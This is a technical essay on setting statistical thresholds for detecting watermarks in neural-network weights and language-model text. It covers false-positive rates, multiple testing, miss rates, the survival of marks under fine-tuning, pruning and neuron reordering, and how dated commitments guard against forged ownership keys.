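To set a threshold, the owner chooses a false-positive rate, which is how often the test may flag a model that has no watermark, and then finds the z-score that gives that rate. If the null distribution is normal, a given rate corresponds to the same z-score in every test.

| Threshold (z) | False-positive rate | About one in | Cosine for a million weights |
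|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 44 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 740 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 3.2 in 100,000 | 31,600 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 2.9 in 10 million | 3.5 million | 0.005 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 0.006 |

The last column is the threshold divided by √d, where d is the number of weights. A false-positive rate of 5% needs a threshold of 1.64, 1% needs 2.33 and one in a million needs 4.75. All these figures assume normally distributed scores and a known null mean and standard deviation, so an owner who estimated the null distribution from a few reference models needs a higher threshold.

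Some papers set the false-positive rate directly, without using a z-score. Huang and colleagues suggest declaring a watermark when the p-value is 0.05 or less, while *WaterMax*, a text watermark, fixes the false-positive rate at one in a million. The second rate is 50,000 times lower, which is much harder to see from the equivalent z-scores of 1.64 and 4.75.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

The table is for a one-sided test, in which only high scores count as evidence of a watermark. In a two-sided test, strongly negative scores count too. The normal curve is symmetrical, so this doubles the false-positive rate, to 6.3 in 100,000 at z = 4. Raising the threshold to 4.16 brings the rate back to 3.2 in 100,000.

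An owner who shifted the weights towards u expects a positive score and should use a one-sided test. Some schemes test for low values instead. *RandMark*, for example, measures the distance between the secret message and the message extracted from the suspect model, so a small value points to a watermark.

A two-sided test is right when the watermark could either raise or lower the score. *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a text watermark that picks at random between a key and its inverse, which have opposite effects on the text. The owner of a weight watermark could similarly shift one licensee's copy along u and another's in the opposite direction. In some networks, a thief can also reverse the score's sign by flipping the signs of the weights on both sides of a layer without changing the network's output.

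The owner has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before seeing the score. An owner who plans a one-sided test for high scores but then counts a score of −4.2 as a detection is running a two-sided test, and its false-positive rate is twice the one they report.

### Where the threshold of 4 comes from

The habit of using z = 4 comes from text watermarking. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the scheme that favours "green" tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step and a text of T tokens contains G green ones, the score is

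z = 2(G − T/2)/√T.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* introduces the threshold as an example: "Suppose we choose to reject the null hypothesis if z>4". It gives the false-positive rate as 3 in 100,000 but gives no reason for choosing 4 over 3.5 or 5.

A threshold of z = 4 suited the texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested. In the simplest version of their scheme, every token in a marked text is green, so z equals √T, where T is the number of tokens, and 16 tokens are enough to reach 4. In the main version, a 200-token text needs 129 green tokens to reach 4. Marked texts contained 159.5 on average, a z-score of about 8.4, so the threshold lay roughly halfway between typical unmarked and marked texts. The team also tabulated the errors at z = 5 and found no false positives at either threshold in any of the 12 settings, but each setting had only about 500 texts, far too few to show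 which threshold was better.

A z-score of 4 became a common default threshold after Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 2023 paper. *SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) reports that it is the built-in threshold of MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit for text watermarks.

The same arithmetic applies to weights, because a score four standard deviations above the mean of a normal curve is equally rare whatever the test measures. The null hypothesis is again that the weights are independent of the key.

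The false-positive rate for a given threshold is less reliable when testing text than when testing weights. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) concludes that the green-list test doesn't appear to keep the false-positive rate low for every possible text while still reliably detecting marked ones, and it allows the threshold to depend on the text. In *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), the z-test flagged unmarked texts at more than its theoretical rate, including 56 of 500 at one setting. With weights and a properly random key, the Beta law holds for every fixed suspect, so one threshold gives the same false-positive rate over keys for all of them.

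*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a related problem in detecting watermarked text. The number of matches expected by chance depends on how predictable the text is. If a test ignores this, the scores of unmarked texts vary more, and the test needs a higher threshold for the same false-positive rate. The paper's detector therefore compares each text with what the unmarked model would give, and uses the scores of unmarked texts to set a separate threshold for each text length.

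The signal can also be much stronger in weights than in short texts. A detector for short texts can't use a threshold of 20, because few marked texts would reach it. In the worked example with a million weights, a fine-tuned copy scored 119 after the owner subtracted the base. That owner could set the threshold at 20 and still detect almost every copy like it. By Cantelli's inequality, the false-positive rate would then be at most 0.25%, even if the null distribution isn't normal.

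### Other published thresholds

Harel-Canada and Sahai use a threshold of 2.0 for SLAM, which marks text by nudging a language model towards certain sentence structures, such as the passive voice. They chose it over MarkLLM's default of 4.0 to compare SLAM with six other watermarks at the same false-positive rate of about 2.3%. They estimated the null distribution from 100 unmarked texts. About two of those should exceed 2.0 by chance, which is enough to check the rate roughly, but 100 texts are too few to test a threshold of 4.0. The lower threshold makes sense for a benchmark, but an owner who used it to accuse people of copying would accuse about one in 44 innocent developers.

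Liu, Guan and colleagues treat a z-score above 10 as high confidence that a chatbot's text carries a watermark and a score from 4 to 10 as moderate confidence, but they don't derive these thresholds from a false-positive rate. Their main method, Water-Probe, lets outsiders test for a watermark. It sends the chatbot similar prompts designed to trigger the same keys and measures whether switching keys changes the answers to each prompt in the same way. The z-score is the resulting similarity minus 0.1, an allowance for bias, divided by the standard deviation over three runs.

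This standard deviation measures how much repeated runs on one model differ, but a null distribution should describe how much unwatermarked models differ from each other. Unwatermarked models scored as low as −64 in the main experiment. In a variant for watermarks with a single fixed key, two scores for unwatermarked models were 4.54 and 14.08. Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Even if differences between runs were the only source of error, Student's t distribution would give a false-positive rate of about 1 in 200 for a single run at a score of 10, whereas a normal curve would give less than 1 in 10²³. The paper nevertheless converts its highest score, 12,702, into a p-value with about 35 million zeros after the decimal point.

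*Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bands, with detection starting at a z-score of 4 and high confidence at 10. It shows that averaging the next-word probabilities of several models with different watermarks largely cancels the marks. After Wu and colleagues averaged three models, the highest remaining score was 3.7, which they count as no detection. A threshold of 3 would count the same score as a surviving watermark. If these scores followed a normal curve, an unmarked model would reach 3.7 about once in 9,000 tests. Wu and colleagues warn that z-scores from different schemes aren't comparable. For a second set of experiments, they set each scheme's threshold at the score that 5% of unmarked texts exceed.

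In *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2025) train models on watermarked text and check whether the models' output carries the watermark. They take a z-score threshold of 4 from earlier work and treat any text that exceeds it as watermarked with a confidence of 1.000. In two of the 12 control settings, which used models trained on ordinary data, 2% of the texts exceeded 4, about 600 times the rate the normal curve predicts. A confidence of 1.000 would be wrong even if the scores fitted the curve perfectly, because the false-positive rate would still be above zero.

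### Screening a million public models

The right threshold also depends on the number of models tested. Suppose a model-sharing site scans a million public models for one owner's watermark. The site uses raw weights because the owner keeps the base private. At z = 4, it should expect about 32 false positives.

Suppose also that ten of the million models are true copies. In the worked example, an exact copy scores about 6, with a standard deviation of about 1, so about 98% of copies reach the threshold of 4. The site would then flag about 42 models, and only about 10 of them (24%) would be copies, even though the test wrongly flags only about three in 100,000 unwatermarked models.

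The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false positive by the number of tests. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. To keep the chance of any false positive at 1%, each of the million tests needs a false-positive rate of one in 100 million, which requires a z-score threshold of about 5.6. At that threshold, the site would miss about a third of the true copies.

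| Number of tests | Expected false positives at z = 4 | Threshold for a 1% chance of any false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 4.3 |
| 1 million | 32 | 5.6 |
| 1 billion | 32,000 | 6.7 |

The threshold rises slowly because the normal curve falls so steeply. Going from a million tests to a billion adds only 1.1.

If the site can run a second test on flagged models, it can keep the threshold at 4 and treat the 42 it flags as candidates. The owner then subtracts the base model's weights from each candidate's and tests again. The z-score of a lightly fine-tuned copy rises from about 6 to about 119, while that of an unrelated model that reached 4 by chance typically drops to about 3. This recovers nearly all the copies that the stricter threshold would miss.

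The figure of 32 is an average over possible keys. Fine-tuned versions of the same base model have nearly the same raw score, so an unlucky key might flag hundreds of them at once, while most keys flag fewer than 32. The Bonferroni correction is still valid, but it is stricter than necessary. If the million models were 100 light fine-tunes of each of 10,000 bases, a threshold of about 4.9 would be enough.

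The site can set a threshold without guessing how related the models are. It can score the whole collection against 99 decoy keys and set the threshold just above the highest score. A scan of a collection without any marked models then has at most a 1% chance of a false positive. The decoys are scored against the same related models as the real key, so their scores already reflect the overlap.

### Testing one named suspect

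An owner who tests one named suspect with one key needs no correction for multiple tests. At z = 4, the owner can quote a false-positive rate of 3.2 in 100,000. The table gives a threshold of 2.3 for a 1% risk, but most people would want a much smaller risk before making a public accusation.

The owner must choose the suspect model for a reason other than its score, such as a tip from an employee or a suspicious similarity in the model's answers. If the owner scans a thousand models and picks the one with the highest score, the number of tests is a thousand, even if the final report mentions only one.

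The tests to count also include those for every key, layer and version that could have led to an accusation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues make this point about a text watermark with several keys and recommend a correction such as Bonferroni's. Suppose an owner has 50 licensees, each with a different key, and tests three published versions of a suspect model. The owner scores ten layers separately and would accept a high score in any of them. That makes 50 × 3 × 10 = 1,500 tests, so keeping the chance of any false positive to 1% requires a z-score threshold of about 4.4.

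Adding up the layers' z-scores by a rule fixed in advance combines the ten layers into one test, which reduces the number of tests to 150 and the threshold to 3.8. An owner who looks at the layers first and adds up only the promising ones loses this advantage. SLAM's detector makes a similar selection among features of the text, dropping any with a z-score below 0.5 before combining the rest. If its seven features were independent and normal, unmarked text would get a combined score of about 1.6 on average instead of 0. Harel-Canada and Sahai correct for this by standardising the combined score a second time, using unmarked texts that went through the same selection. An owner who drops weak layers can do the same with decoy keys.

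Owners can easily undercount their tests. Trying both the raw weights and their difference from the base model counts as two tests, and so does trying two ways of matching up the neurons. With a threshold of z = 4, the chance of any false positive stays below 1% for up to about 315 tests, so an owner who tests one suspect model in a handful of ways is well within that limit.

### Why the p-value is not the probability of innocence

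An unwatermarked model has a 3.2 in 100,000 chance of scoring 4 or higher. This p-value is not the probability that a model with a score of 4 is unwatermarked. In the scan of a million models, three quarters of the flagged models were unwatermarked, because unwatermarked models outnumbered the copies by 100,000 to one.

Bayes' rule combines the test result with what the owner knew before:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (power / false-positive rate).

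If a test has 98% power and a z-score threshold of 4, a positive result multiplies the odds that the model carries the watermark by about 31,000.

| Chance of a watermark before the test | Chance after a positive result at z = 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 24% |
| 1 in a million | 3% |

The same result is nearly conclusive if the owner already had good reason to suspect the model, but it is weak evidence if the model was picked at random from a large collection.

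The exact score is more informative than whether it reached the threshold. If a marked model's score is normal with mean 6 and standard deviation 1, a score of exactly 4 is about 400 (e⁶) times as likely with a watermark as without one, and a score of 6 is about 66 million times as likely. If the prior chance of a watermark is one in 100,000, a score of 4 raises the probability to only 0.4%, while a score of 6 raises it to 99.8%. The owner should therefore report the score as well as the verdict, because people will disagree about the prior chance and can then apply their own.

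### Why perfect separation does not set the threshold

Papers often summarise a detector by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen marked item scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 1.00 means that every marked item in the experiment scored above every unmarked one.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate at a given threshold, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave the AUC unchanged, but nearly every unmarked item would then exceed a threshold of 4. *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) tests a text watermark on 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts for each of two language models. For Gemma-7B, the AUC was 1.000, and 1.2% of the unmarked texts exceeded the default threshold. For OPT-6.7B, the AUC was 0.996, but 15.4% exceeded it. The second rate would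 mean accusing about one innocent writer in six or seven, although the paper describes both rates as "extremely low".

A small experiment with perfect separation is also consistent with a wide range of thresholds. Wu and Cao perfectly separated three marked passages from 60 unmarked ones, but with only 60 unmarked passages, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5%.

Suppose an owner scores 20 unmarked models between −2 and 2 and 20 marked copies between 5 and 8. Any threshold from just above 2 to 5 separates the two groups perfectly, but if unmarked models' scores follow a standard normal distribution, the false-positive rate is about 80,000 times higher at the bottom of that range than at the top. At the midpoint, 3.5, the rate is 2.3 in 10,000. That may be acceptable for testing a single suspect, but a scan of a million models would produce about 230 false positives.

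## How often the test misses a watermarked model

A higher threshold makes it less likely that an innocent developer is accused, but it also makes the test miss more real copies. The number it misses depends on how high watermarked models usually score. In the example with a million weights, an exact copy has an expected raw z-score of 6, with a standard deviation of about 1.

Let m be a marked model's expected score and t the threshold. If the score is normal with a standard deviation of 1, it equals m + X, where X is a standard normal variable. The test misses the model when m + X is below t, which happens when X is below t − m. The miss rate is therefore

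Φ(t − m),

where Φ, the normal cumulative distribution, gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value.

| Expected score m | Miss rate at t = 3 | Miss rate at t = 4 | Miss rate at t = 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 50% | 95% |
| 4.5 | 6.7% | 31% | 86% |
| 6 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 34% |
| 8 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 0.8% |

The last column uses the threshold for scanning a million models. To miss only 1% of copies, the owner needs an expected score 2.33 above the threshold, whatever the threshold is.

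The standard deviation of 1 describes the uncertainty before the owner draws the key. Once the model is marked, the owner can score it to find out exactly what an unaltered copy would score. If that score is too low, the owner should enlarge the shift rather than draw new keys until one gives a high score. The best of 1,000 keys would typically give the unmarked base a z-score of about 3.2, so other people's unmarked fine-tunes of the same base would also score about 3.2.

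### Choosing the strength and the threshold together

If the weights have a mean of zero and a standard deviation s, a row of d weights has length s√d. A shift of length ε then gives a cosine of about ε/(s√d), and multiplying by √d gives an expected raw score of

m = ε/s.

The number of weights cancels out, so a shift of 0.12 gives a z-score of 6 whether it is spread over one million weights or four million. With four million, each weight changes by half as much.

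The owner can therefore calculate the necessary shift from the two error rates. A scan of a million models needs a threshold of 5.6, and keeping the miss rate to 1% requires an expected score of about 7.9. With s = 0.02, that takes a shift of about 0.16. If the owner can subtract the base weights, and later fine-tuning moves the weights by a length of 1, a shift of 0.008 gives an expected score of 8.

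The smaller shift matters because the damage to a well-trained model grows roughly with the square of the shift's length. Increasing the shift from 0.12 to 0.16 raises the expected damage by about 78%, while a shift of 0.008 would do about 1/400 of the damage of a shift of 0.16.

Published schemes differ widely in how much they reduce a model's quality. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, marked Llama3-8B without measurable loss. Its average score over ten benchmarks was 65.56 before marking and about 65.58 after. In *SEAL*, the average change over 15 benchmarks rose from 2.2 percentage points with a 64-bit mark to 5.8 points with a 512-bit mark.

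The timing of the mark also matters, because a mark inserted early in training changes the model's error rate less than a late one but weakens more by the end. In a 2026 specification on neural network watermarking, the standards body MPAI evaluates a method that overwrites randomly chosen weights and later checks their correlation with the stored values. Overwriting 16,144 weights of a small image classifier changed its error rate by 1% when done at the start of training and by 175% when done at epoch 90 (after 90 passes through the data). With 512 overwritten weights, the final correlation was about 0.71 for a mark inserted at the start and 0.999 for one inserted at epoch 90.

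### How ordinary changes move the score

Any later change to a copy affects the score either by reducing the mark's dot product with u or by lengthening the test vector.

Fine-tuning lowers the score mainly by lengthening the test vector. In the example, it would have to move the weights by about 22, more than their original length of 20, to bring the expected raw score down to 4. With the base subtracted, it would have to move them by about 30. Both figures assume that fine-tuning does not tend to push the weights back along u.

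Real fine-tuning seems to leave much of a model's weights in place. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and identified all 69 related pairs from their weights. One model, Llemma, had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. Their test uses no key, so it doesn't directly measure whether a watermark survives.

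Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest. Quantisation rounds the weights to a few evenly spaced levels to save memory. Both treat each weight according to its own value. If the weights are normally distributed, both multiply the expected raw score by the cosine between the weights before and after the change, which follows from a result Julian Bussgang published in 1952. Merging averages the weights of two models. If only one of them carries the mark, an equal merge halves the shift.

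The table applies these rules to an exact copy in the example. It assumes that the largest weight is 0.1 and that the other model in the merge is an unmarked fine-tune of the same base, at a distance of 1 from it.

| Change to the copy | Expected raw score | Miss rate at t = 4 | Expected score, base subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 2.3% | 1,000 |
| Smallest 50% of weights set to zero | 5.8 | 3.8% | 21 |
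| Smallest 90% of weights set to zero | 4.0 | 51% | 3.5 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 6.0 | 2.3% | 470 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 5.9 | 3.0% | 29 |
| Equal merge with an unmarked fine-tune | 3.0 | 84% | 119 |

A shift of about 0.0001 per weight survives rounding to levels 0.014 apart. The shift moves only about one weight in 150 to a different level, but each of those weights moves by a full step, usually in the direction of the key, so the total shift is on average the same as before rounding. Similarly, when a model is pruned, the shift determines whether a few weights near the cut-off are kept or removed.

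Subtracting the base works less well after pruning or rounding, because the difference also contains everything those changes removed. The owner can recover most of the loss. After pruning, the owner can leave the zeroed positions out of both vectors and rescale the rest of u to length one, which raises the half-pruned copy's score from 21 to about 707. After rounding, the owner can round the base to the suspect's levels before subtracting, which raises the 4-bit score from 29 to about 103. Neither step uses the key to prepare the test vector, so the null distribution stays valid.

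### Survival in published tests

MPAI's measurements are the closest to the cosine test. They correlate 512 stored values with the weights at the same positions. For an unrelated model, this correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.044. The evaluation covers two image classifiers after added noise, up to ten epochs of fine-tuning, rounding to as little as 2 bits, and pruning of up to 90% of the weights. The lowest correlation was 0.61, a z-score of about 14, with enough noise to raise the classifier's error rate about fivefold. The specification requires only a 5% significance level for detection, but these marks would also have passed a z-score threshold of 4.

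A watermark in the weights can be much harder to detect from the model's text than from the weights themselves. *MarkTune* reports detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, which corresponds to a z-score threshold of 2.33. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1, we could use the miss-rate formula to calculate the expected scores from those detection rates, and then the miss rates at a threshold of 4.

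| Change to the model | Detected at 1% false positives | Implied expected score | Implied miss rate at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 4.1 | 45% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 75.4% | 3.0 | 84% |
| Pruning 20% of weights | 83.8% | 3.3 | 75% |
| Equal merge with another model | 58.4% | 2.5 | 93% |

The last two columns are only approximate, since marked texts probably vary more than that. They do show that a detection rate at 1% false positives is a poor predictor of the rate under a stricter test. The changes barely affected the quality of the text, so a thief would have no reason to avoid them.

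To embed a watermark that can be read from the weights, Guo and colleagues choose 50 rows of the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token, and adjust a few numbers in each row until the row satisfies a secret equation. To test a suspect model, they measure how closely each row satisfies the equation and rank the result against results from random keys. With one of their settings, a row counts as a match if it ranks in the top 20%, and the test declares a watermark if at least 30 of the 50 rows match. A wrong key would pass about 7 times in 10 billion.

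In tests on Llama3-8B, Phi3-4B and Gemma-2B, rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits left detection at 100%, except for Gemma-2B at 4 bits in the multi-user version, where it fell to 84%. Detection stayed close to 100% after pruning 10% of the model. Pruning more than 30% made the models themselves much less accurate.

The detection rates for fine-tuned models are calculated rather than measured. After five epochs on up to 100,000 examples, most rows still ranked in the top 20%. The calculation assumes that each row does so independently with a probability of 80%, which gives a detection rate of 99.96%. For Gemma-2B, it uses a probability of 70% and a lower requirement of 28 rows, which gives 98.77%. But one fine-tuning run affects all 50 rows at once, so their failures may not be independent. If some runs damage many rows together, misses will be more common than the formula predicts.

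The bits in *SEAL* come from a model's hidden states, or activations. For each bit, the ower takes a fact the model knows, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and edits the model so that its hidden state for "Paris" points towards one of two secret vectors. To read the bit, the owner checks which vector has the higher cosine similarity to that hidden state. In tests on six language models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the average share of wrong bits never exceeded 0.95% when the testers could see the hidden states.

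A low bit error rate can still produce many misses, because the scheme accepts a claim only if every bit is correct. After fine-tuning that trained only small added modules, 0.63% of the bits in a 64-bit mark were wrong. If the errors were independent, a third of the models would have at least one wrong bit and be missed. The reported average and spread also fit two wrong bits in one run out of five and none in the others, which would be a miss rate of 20%. The strict rule is unnecessary, because MeMark's threshold of 51 matching bits out of 64 would still keep false positives very rare. That threshold would allow up to 13 errors, so the owner would almost never miss these models.

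The tests were also milder than they sound. By default, they assume that the attacker changes only layers 5 to 10, and the merge combines a marked model with its own fine-tuned version, which also carries the mark. Whether a mark survives can depend on how much of the model someone trains. *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes* (2026), which marks an image generator, could recover 96% of messages after fine-tuning of only the parameters that carried the mark, but only 6% after fine-tuning of the whole model. That mark is in the generator's behaviour, so the figures don't apply to a cosine test on weights, but any claim that a mark survives should cover training of the whole model.

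### Reordered and rescaled neurons

Noise and fine-tuning weaken the mark gradually, but reordering a layer's neurons can hide it completely in one step. Adjusting the next layer to match keeps the model's outputs unchanged, but the mark no longer lines up with u. The test then misses almost 100% of marked models at a threshold of 4, however strong the mark. Rescaling neurons changes the raw cosine less, but it can make subtracting the base model's weights unreliable.

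Akimenkov, Obydenkov and colleagues (2026) measured both the problem and a remedy in *AWA*, using image classifiers marked with an earlier scheme called NeuralMark. Before reordering, they detected every mark at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Afterwards, they detected 4% on one dataset and 6% on another, although the classifiers were as accurate as before. Ordinary fine-tuning for 100 epochs caused no misses.

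Their remedy restores the order in four steps:

1. Run the owner's model and the suspect on the same set of images and record how each neuron responds.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the responses of every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
3. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, and reorder the suspect's neurons accordingly.
4. Do the same for the previous layer, since its order determines the order of the inputs.

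Realignment brought detection back to 100% on both datasets. Without it, the scheme of Uchida and colleagues had a detection rate of 33%, averaged over three kinds of reordering. The scheme averages over filters, which probably protects it from only one of the three.

Someone can also add redundant neurons that leave the output unchanged. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combined this with reordering and rescaling, and tested nine watermarking schemes on four image networks: ResNet-18, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and DenseNet. The share of matching watermark bits fell from 0.91–1.00 to 0.38–0.63, where 0.5 is chance, and the networks' accuracy didn't change.

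The recovery program, CANON, relies on the fact that redundant neurons must cancel or duplicate each other to keep the output the same. It runs the suspect model on sample inputs, finds neurons whose responses show these patterns, removes or combines them, and adjusts every later layer that uses their output. All nine schemes then returned to their original scores on all four networks, usually within a minute.

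Those scores depend on a check that the recovered weights match a clean reference copy, apart from order and scale. Every model in the experiment passed. Jiang and colleagues also give a fallback score for cases where the check fails or the owner has no reference copy. That score stayed near 0.5 for eight of the nine schemes, so an owner should keep an exact copy of every marked release. The experiments covered only image networks, so they don't show how well the method would work on large language models.

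### Searching for the best alignment

A search that detects copies the test would otherwise miss can also raise the scores of unmarked models. Suppose the million weights in the example belong to 1,000 neurons with 1,000 weights each, and the owner reorders the suspect's neurons to get the highest possible cosine with u. Each neuron of an unmarked model can be paired with any of 1,000 sections of the key, and some will fit well by chance. The best matching of all 1,000 neurons would give the unmarked model a z-score of about 100.

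The simplest way to avoid this is to match the suspect to the unmarked base, as Guo and colleagues do with the embedding weights. An owner who matches it to the marked release instead must repeat the same search when computing the null scores. For each decoy key, the owner shifts the base along that key to build a decoy release, matches the suspect to it, and computes the score. The rank of the real key's score among the decoy scores then gives a valid p-value.

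Zhu and colleagues faced the same choice in their test of whether two models come from separate random starts. Their exact version randomly reorders one model's neurons many times and compares each reordered copy with the other model, using the same measure as for the original pair. It gives valid p-values, but a thief who reorders the neurons can defeat it. A second version aligns the neurons first and can withstand reordering, but its p-values are not guaranteed to be valid. On 141 independent pairs, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be. This result is reassuring for a 5% test, but 141 pairs are far too few to check a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

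### A theorem about removing the mark

Christ and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, nobody can remove their mark without ruining the model. With n biases and a key of standard deviation σ, the mark has a length of about σ√n. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- After seeing the marked model, the thief's beliefs about the original biases follow a normal distribution centred on the marked ones, with standard deviation σ.
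- The loss of quality is the distance between the altered biases and the original ones.

The theorem is about the detector that reads the weights. It states that an efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of producing biases that escape detection while staying within σn/√(log n) of the original. Removing the mark therefore takes a change almost √n times as large as the one that added it.

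To escape detection, the thief has to move the model's parameters a long way against the key without knowing which way the key points. Moving them a distance R in any direction the thief picks changes their dot product with the key by a random amount, typically σR. In the earlier example with 50,000 biases and σ = 0.5, the thief has to lower the dot product from about 12,500 to 5,000. Even a move of 3,750, more than 30 times the length of the mark, would do this only about 3 times in 100,000.

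Similarly, in the cosine test, a change unrelated to the key lowers the expected score to t only when it is about √d/t times as long as the mark. This is why fine-tuning in the worked example had to reach a length of 30 to lower the score that far.

Both assumptions can fail. A thief who has the unmarked base knows the original weights, and one with good training data can learn something about them. The distance the weights move is also a poor measure of lost quality, since reordering the neurons moves them a long way without reducing the model's quality. The theorem is best read as showing that changes made without knowledge of the original weights are inefficient. It does not cover better-informed attacks.

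Christ and colleagues tested for the mark in responses of about 300 tokens from two language models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B. For the smaller model, the test detected at least 80% of marked responses when σ was 0.5 or more. They then added further random noise to the biases of the larger model. With noise as large as the mark, the test still detected more than 80% of marked responses when σ was at least 0.6. With twice as much noise and σ = 1, it detected at least 50%, but another language model rated the quality of the text at 0 out of 100, compared with about 60 for text from the unmarked model.

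Many of the misses occurred because the damaged models repeated themselves and produced too few distinct tokens for the detector, rather than because the mark was lost. At σ = 0.3, the guarantee for text is of little use below about 125 distinct tokens, and most responses had fewer than 100. An owner with the weights could avoid this problem by testing them directly. With noise twice the size of the mark, the cosine between the change in the biases and the key would still be about 0.45, which for 50,000 biases is a z-score of about 100.

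## When a high score does not prove ownership

A z-score of 6 has a p-value of one in a billion only if whoever chose the key knew nothing about the suspect's weights. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) describes a theoretical p-value as a guarantee about a random key. A dishonest claimant can break that condition by adjusting a key to fit the suspect's weights, instead of adjusting the weights to fit the key as an owner would.

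### Keys made to fit the suspect

The simplest way to forge a key is to scale the suspect's own weights to length one and present them as the secret direction. The cosine is then exactly 1, which for a million weights is a z-score of 1,000. A judge would notice that the key is just the rescaled weights, but the forger can hide the match by drawing a random direction, adding 0.006 times the suspect's normalised weights and rescaling the sum to length one. The resulting key looks random and has a z-score of about 6, like the genuine key on an exact copy in the worked example.

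Subtracting the base gives a forger another way to cheat, even with an honestly chosen key. The forger picks a random direction u as the key, subtracts 0.12u from the suspect's weights and calls the result their private base. The change is tiny, so this "base" works about as well as the suspect. Subtracting it from the suspect's weights leaves exactly 0.12u, so the cosine with u is again 1.

Riaño and colleagues tried fitting an ownership claim to an unmarked spiking network. A random key matched 13 of 32 bits, but all 32 matched when the claimant chose the positions and bits after inspecting the network's internal states. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025, final version 2026), Yao, Song and Jin did something similar with Uchida and colleagues' weight watermark. They made up a false message, froze the network's weights and adjusted the secret matrix until it extracted every bit of that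 message from the weights.

### What it costs to search for a key

A fixed public rule prevents the claimant from choosing the direction u freely. The claimant supplies a short seed, and a published program expands it into u. If the program is one-way, nobody can practically work back from a desired direction to a seed, so a forger has to try seeds one after another. Kallas and Furon (2022) point out in *ROSE* that this takes about 1/p tries. The table assumes a graphics processor that generates 100 billion random numbers a second, with a million numbers per key.

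| Score to reach | Average number of keys | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31,600 | 0.3 seconds |
| 4.75 | 1 million | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 1 billion | 3 hours |
| 8 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 500 years |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 42 billion years |

A z-score of 6 is strong evidence if the claimant fixed the key in advance, but weak if they could have searched for a key that scores well. Kallas and Furon recommend that the judge assume the claimant is a fraud and measure both the p-value and the work needed to forge it.

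One seed must generate the whole key. If each of ten layers had its own seed, a forger could search the layers separately and reach a score of 4 in each after about 316,000 tries in total. The combined score, which is the sum of the ten scores divided by √10, would then be 12.6. Kallas and Furon prevent the same attack on their trigger watermark by hashing all the trigger images together, so that altering one image changes the required answers for all of them.

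A forger might also try to improve a seed step by step. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) reports such a search on robot-control models. The search found a key that scored high by luck on one recorded episode, but over a group of episodes that key scored −1.3, while the true key scored 39.0. A file of weights has no new episodes to test a key on, so a key that scores high on it by luck will keep that score. The judge therefore needs to know when the claimant chose the key.

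### How a dated commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing one character of the file changes the string completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string under a modern function such as SHA-256. An owner can use this to prove later that a key already existed:

1. Before releasing the marked model, the owner puts the seed, the test procedure, their name and the hashes of the base and the marked model into one file.
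2. The owner hashes the file and sends the result to a timestamp service or a public ledger.
3. In a dispute, the owner gives the file to the judge, who hashes it again and compares the result with the dated one.

The published hash doesn't reveal the key as long as nobody can guess the file's contents. Riaño and colleagues therefore require at least 128 bits of randomness in the key. They also record the length of each item. Otherwise "AB" followed by "C" would give the same hash as "A" followed by "BC", and the owner could later choose between the two readings. *HDMark* (2026) also has the owner commit to the key and their identity, to prevent a later search for a key that happens to pass. The owner should show the opened file only to the judge, since anyone else who learns u can remove the mark.

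A dated commitment proves that the key existed by that date. It proves that the key is independent of the suspect model only if the claimant had no access by then to the suspect or any of its ancestors. Suppose a forger fits a key to a public base model, commits to it, and a month later accuses somebody who has just fine-tuned that base. The commitment is older than the suspect, but fine-tuning moved the weights a distance of 1 from a starting norm of 20, so the cosine is still 0.999. The judge should also score the key on the suspect's known ancestors. If a public ancestor scores as high and is older than the commitment, the score is no evidence against the person who fine-tuned it.

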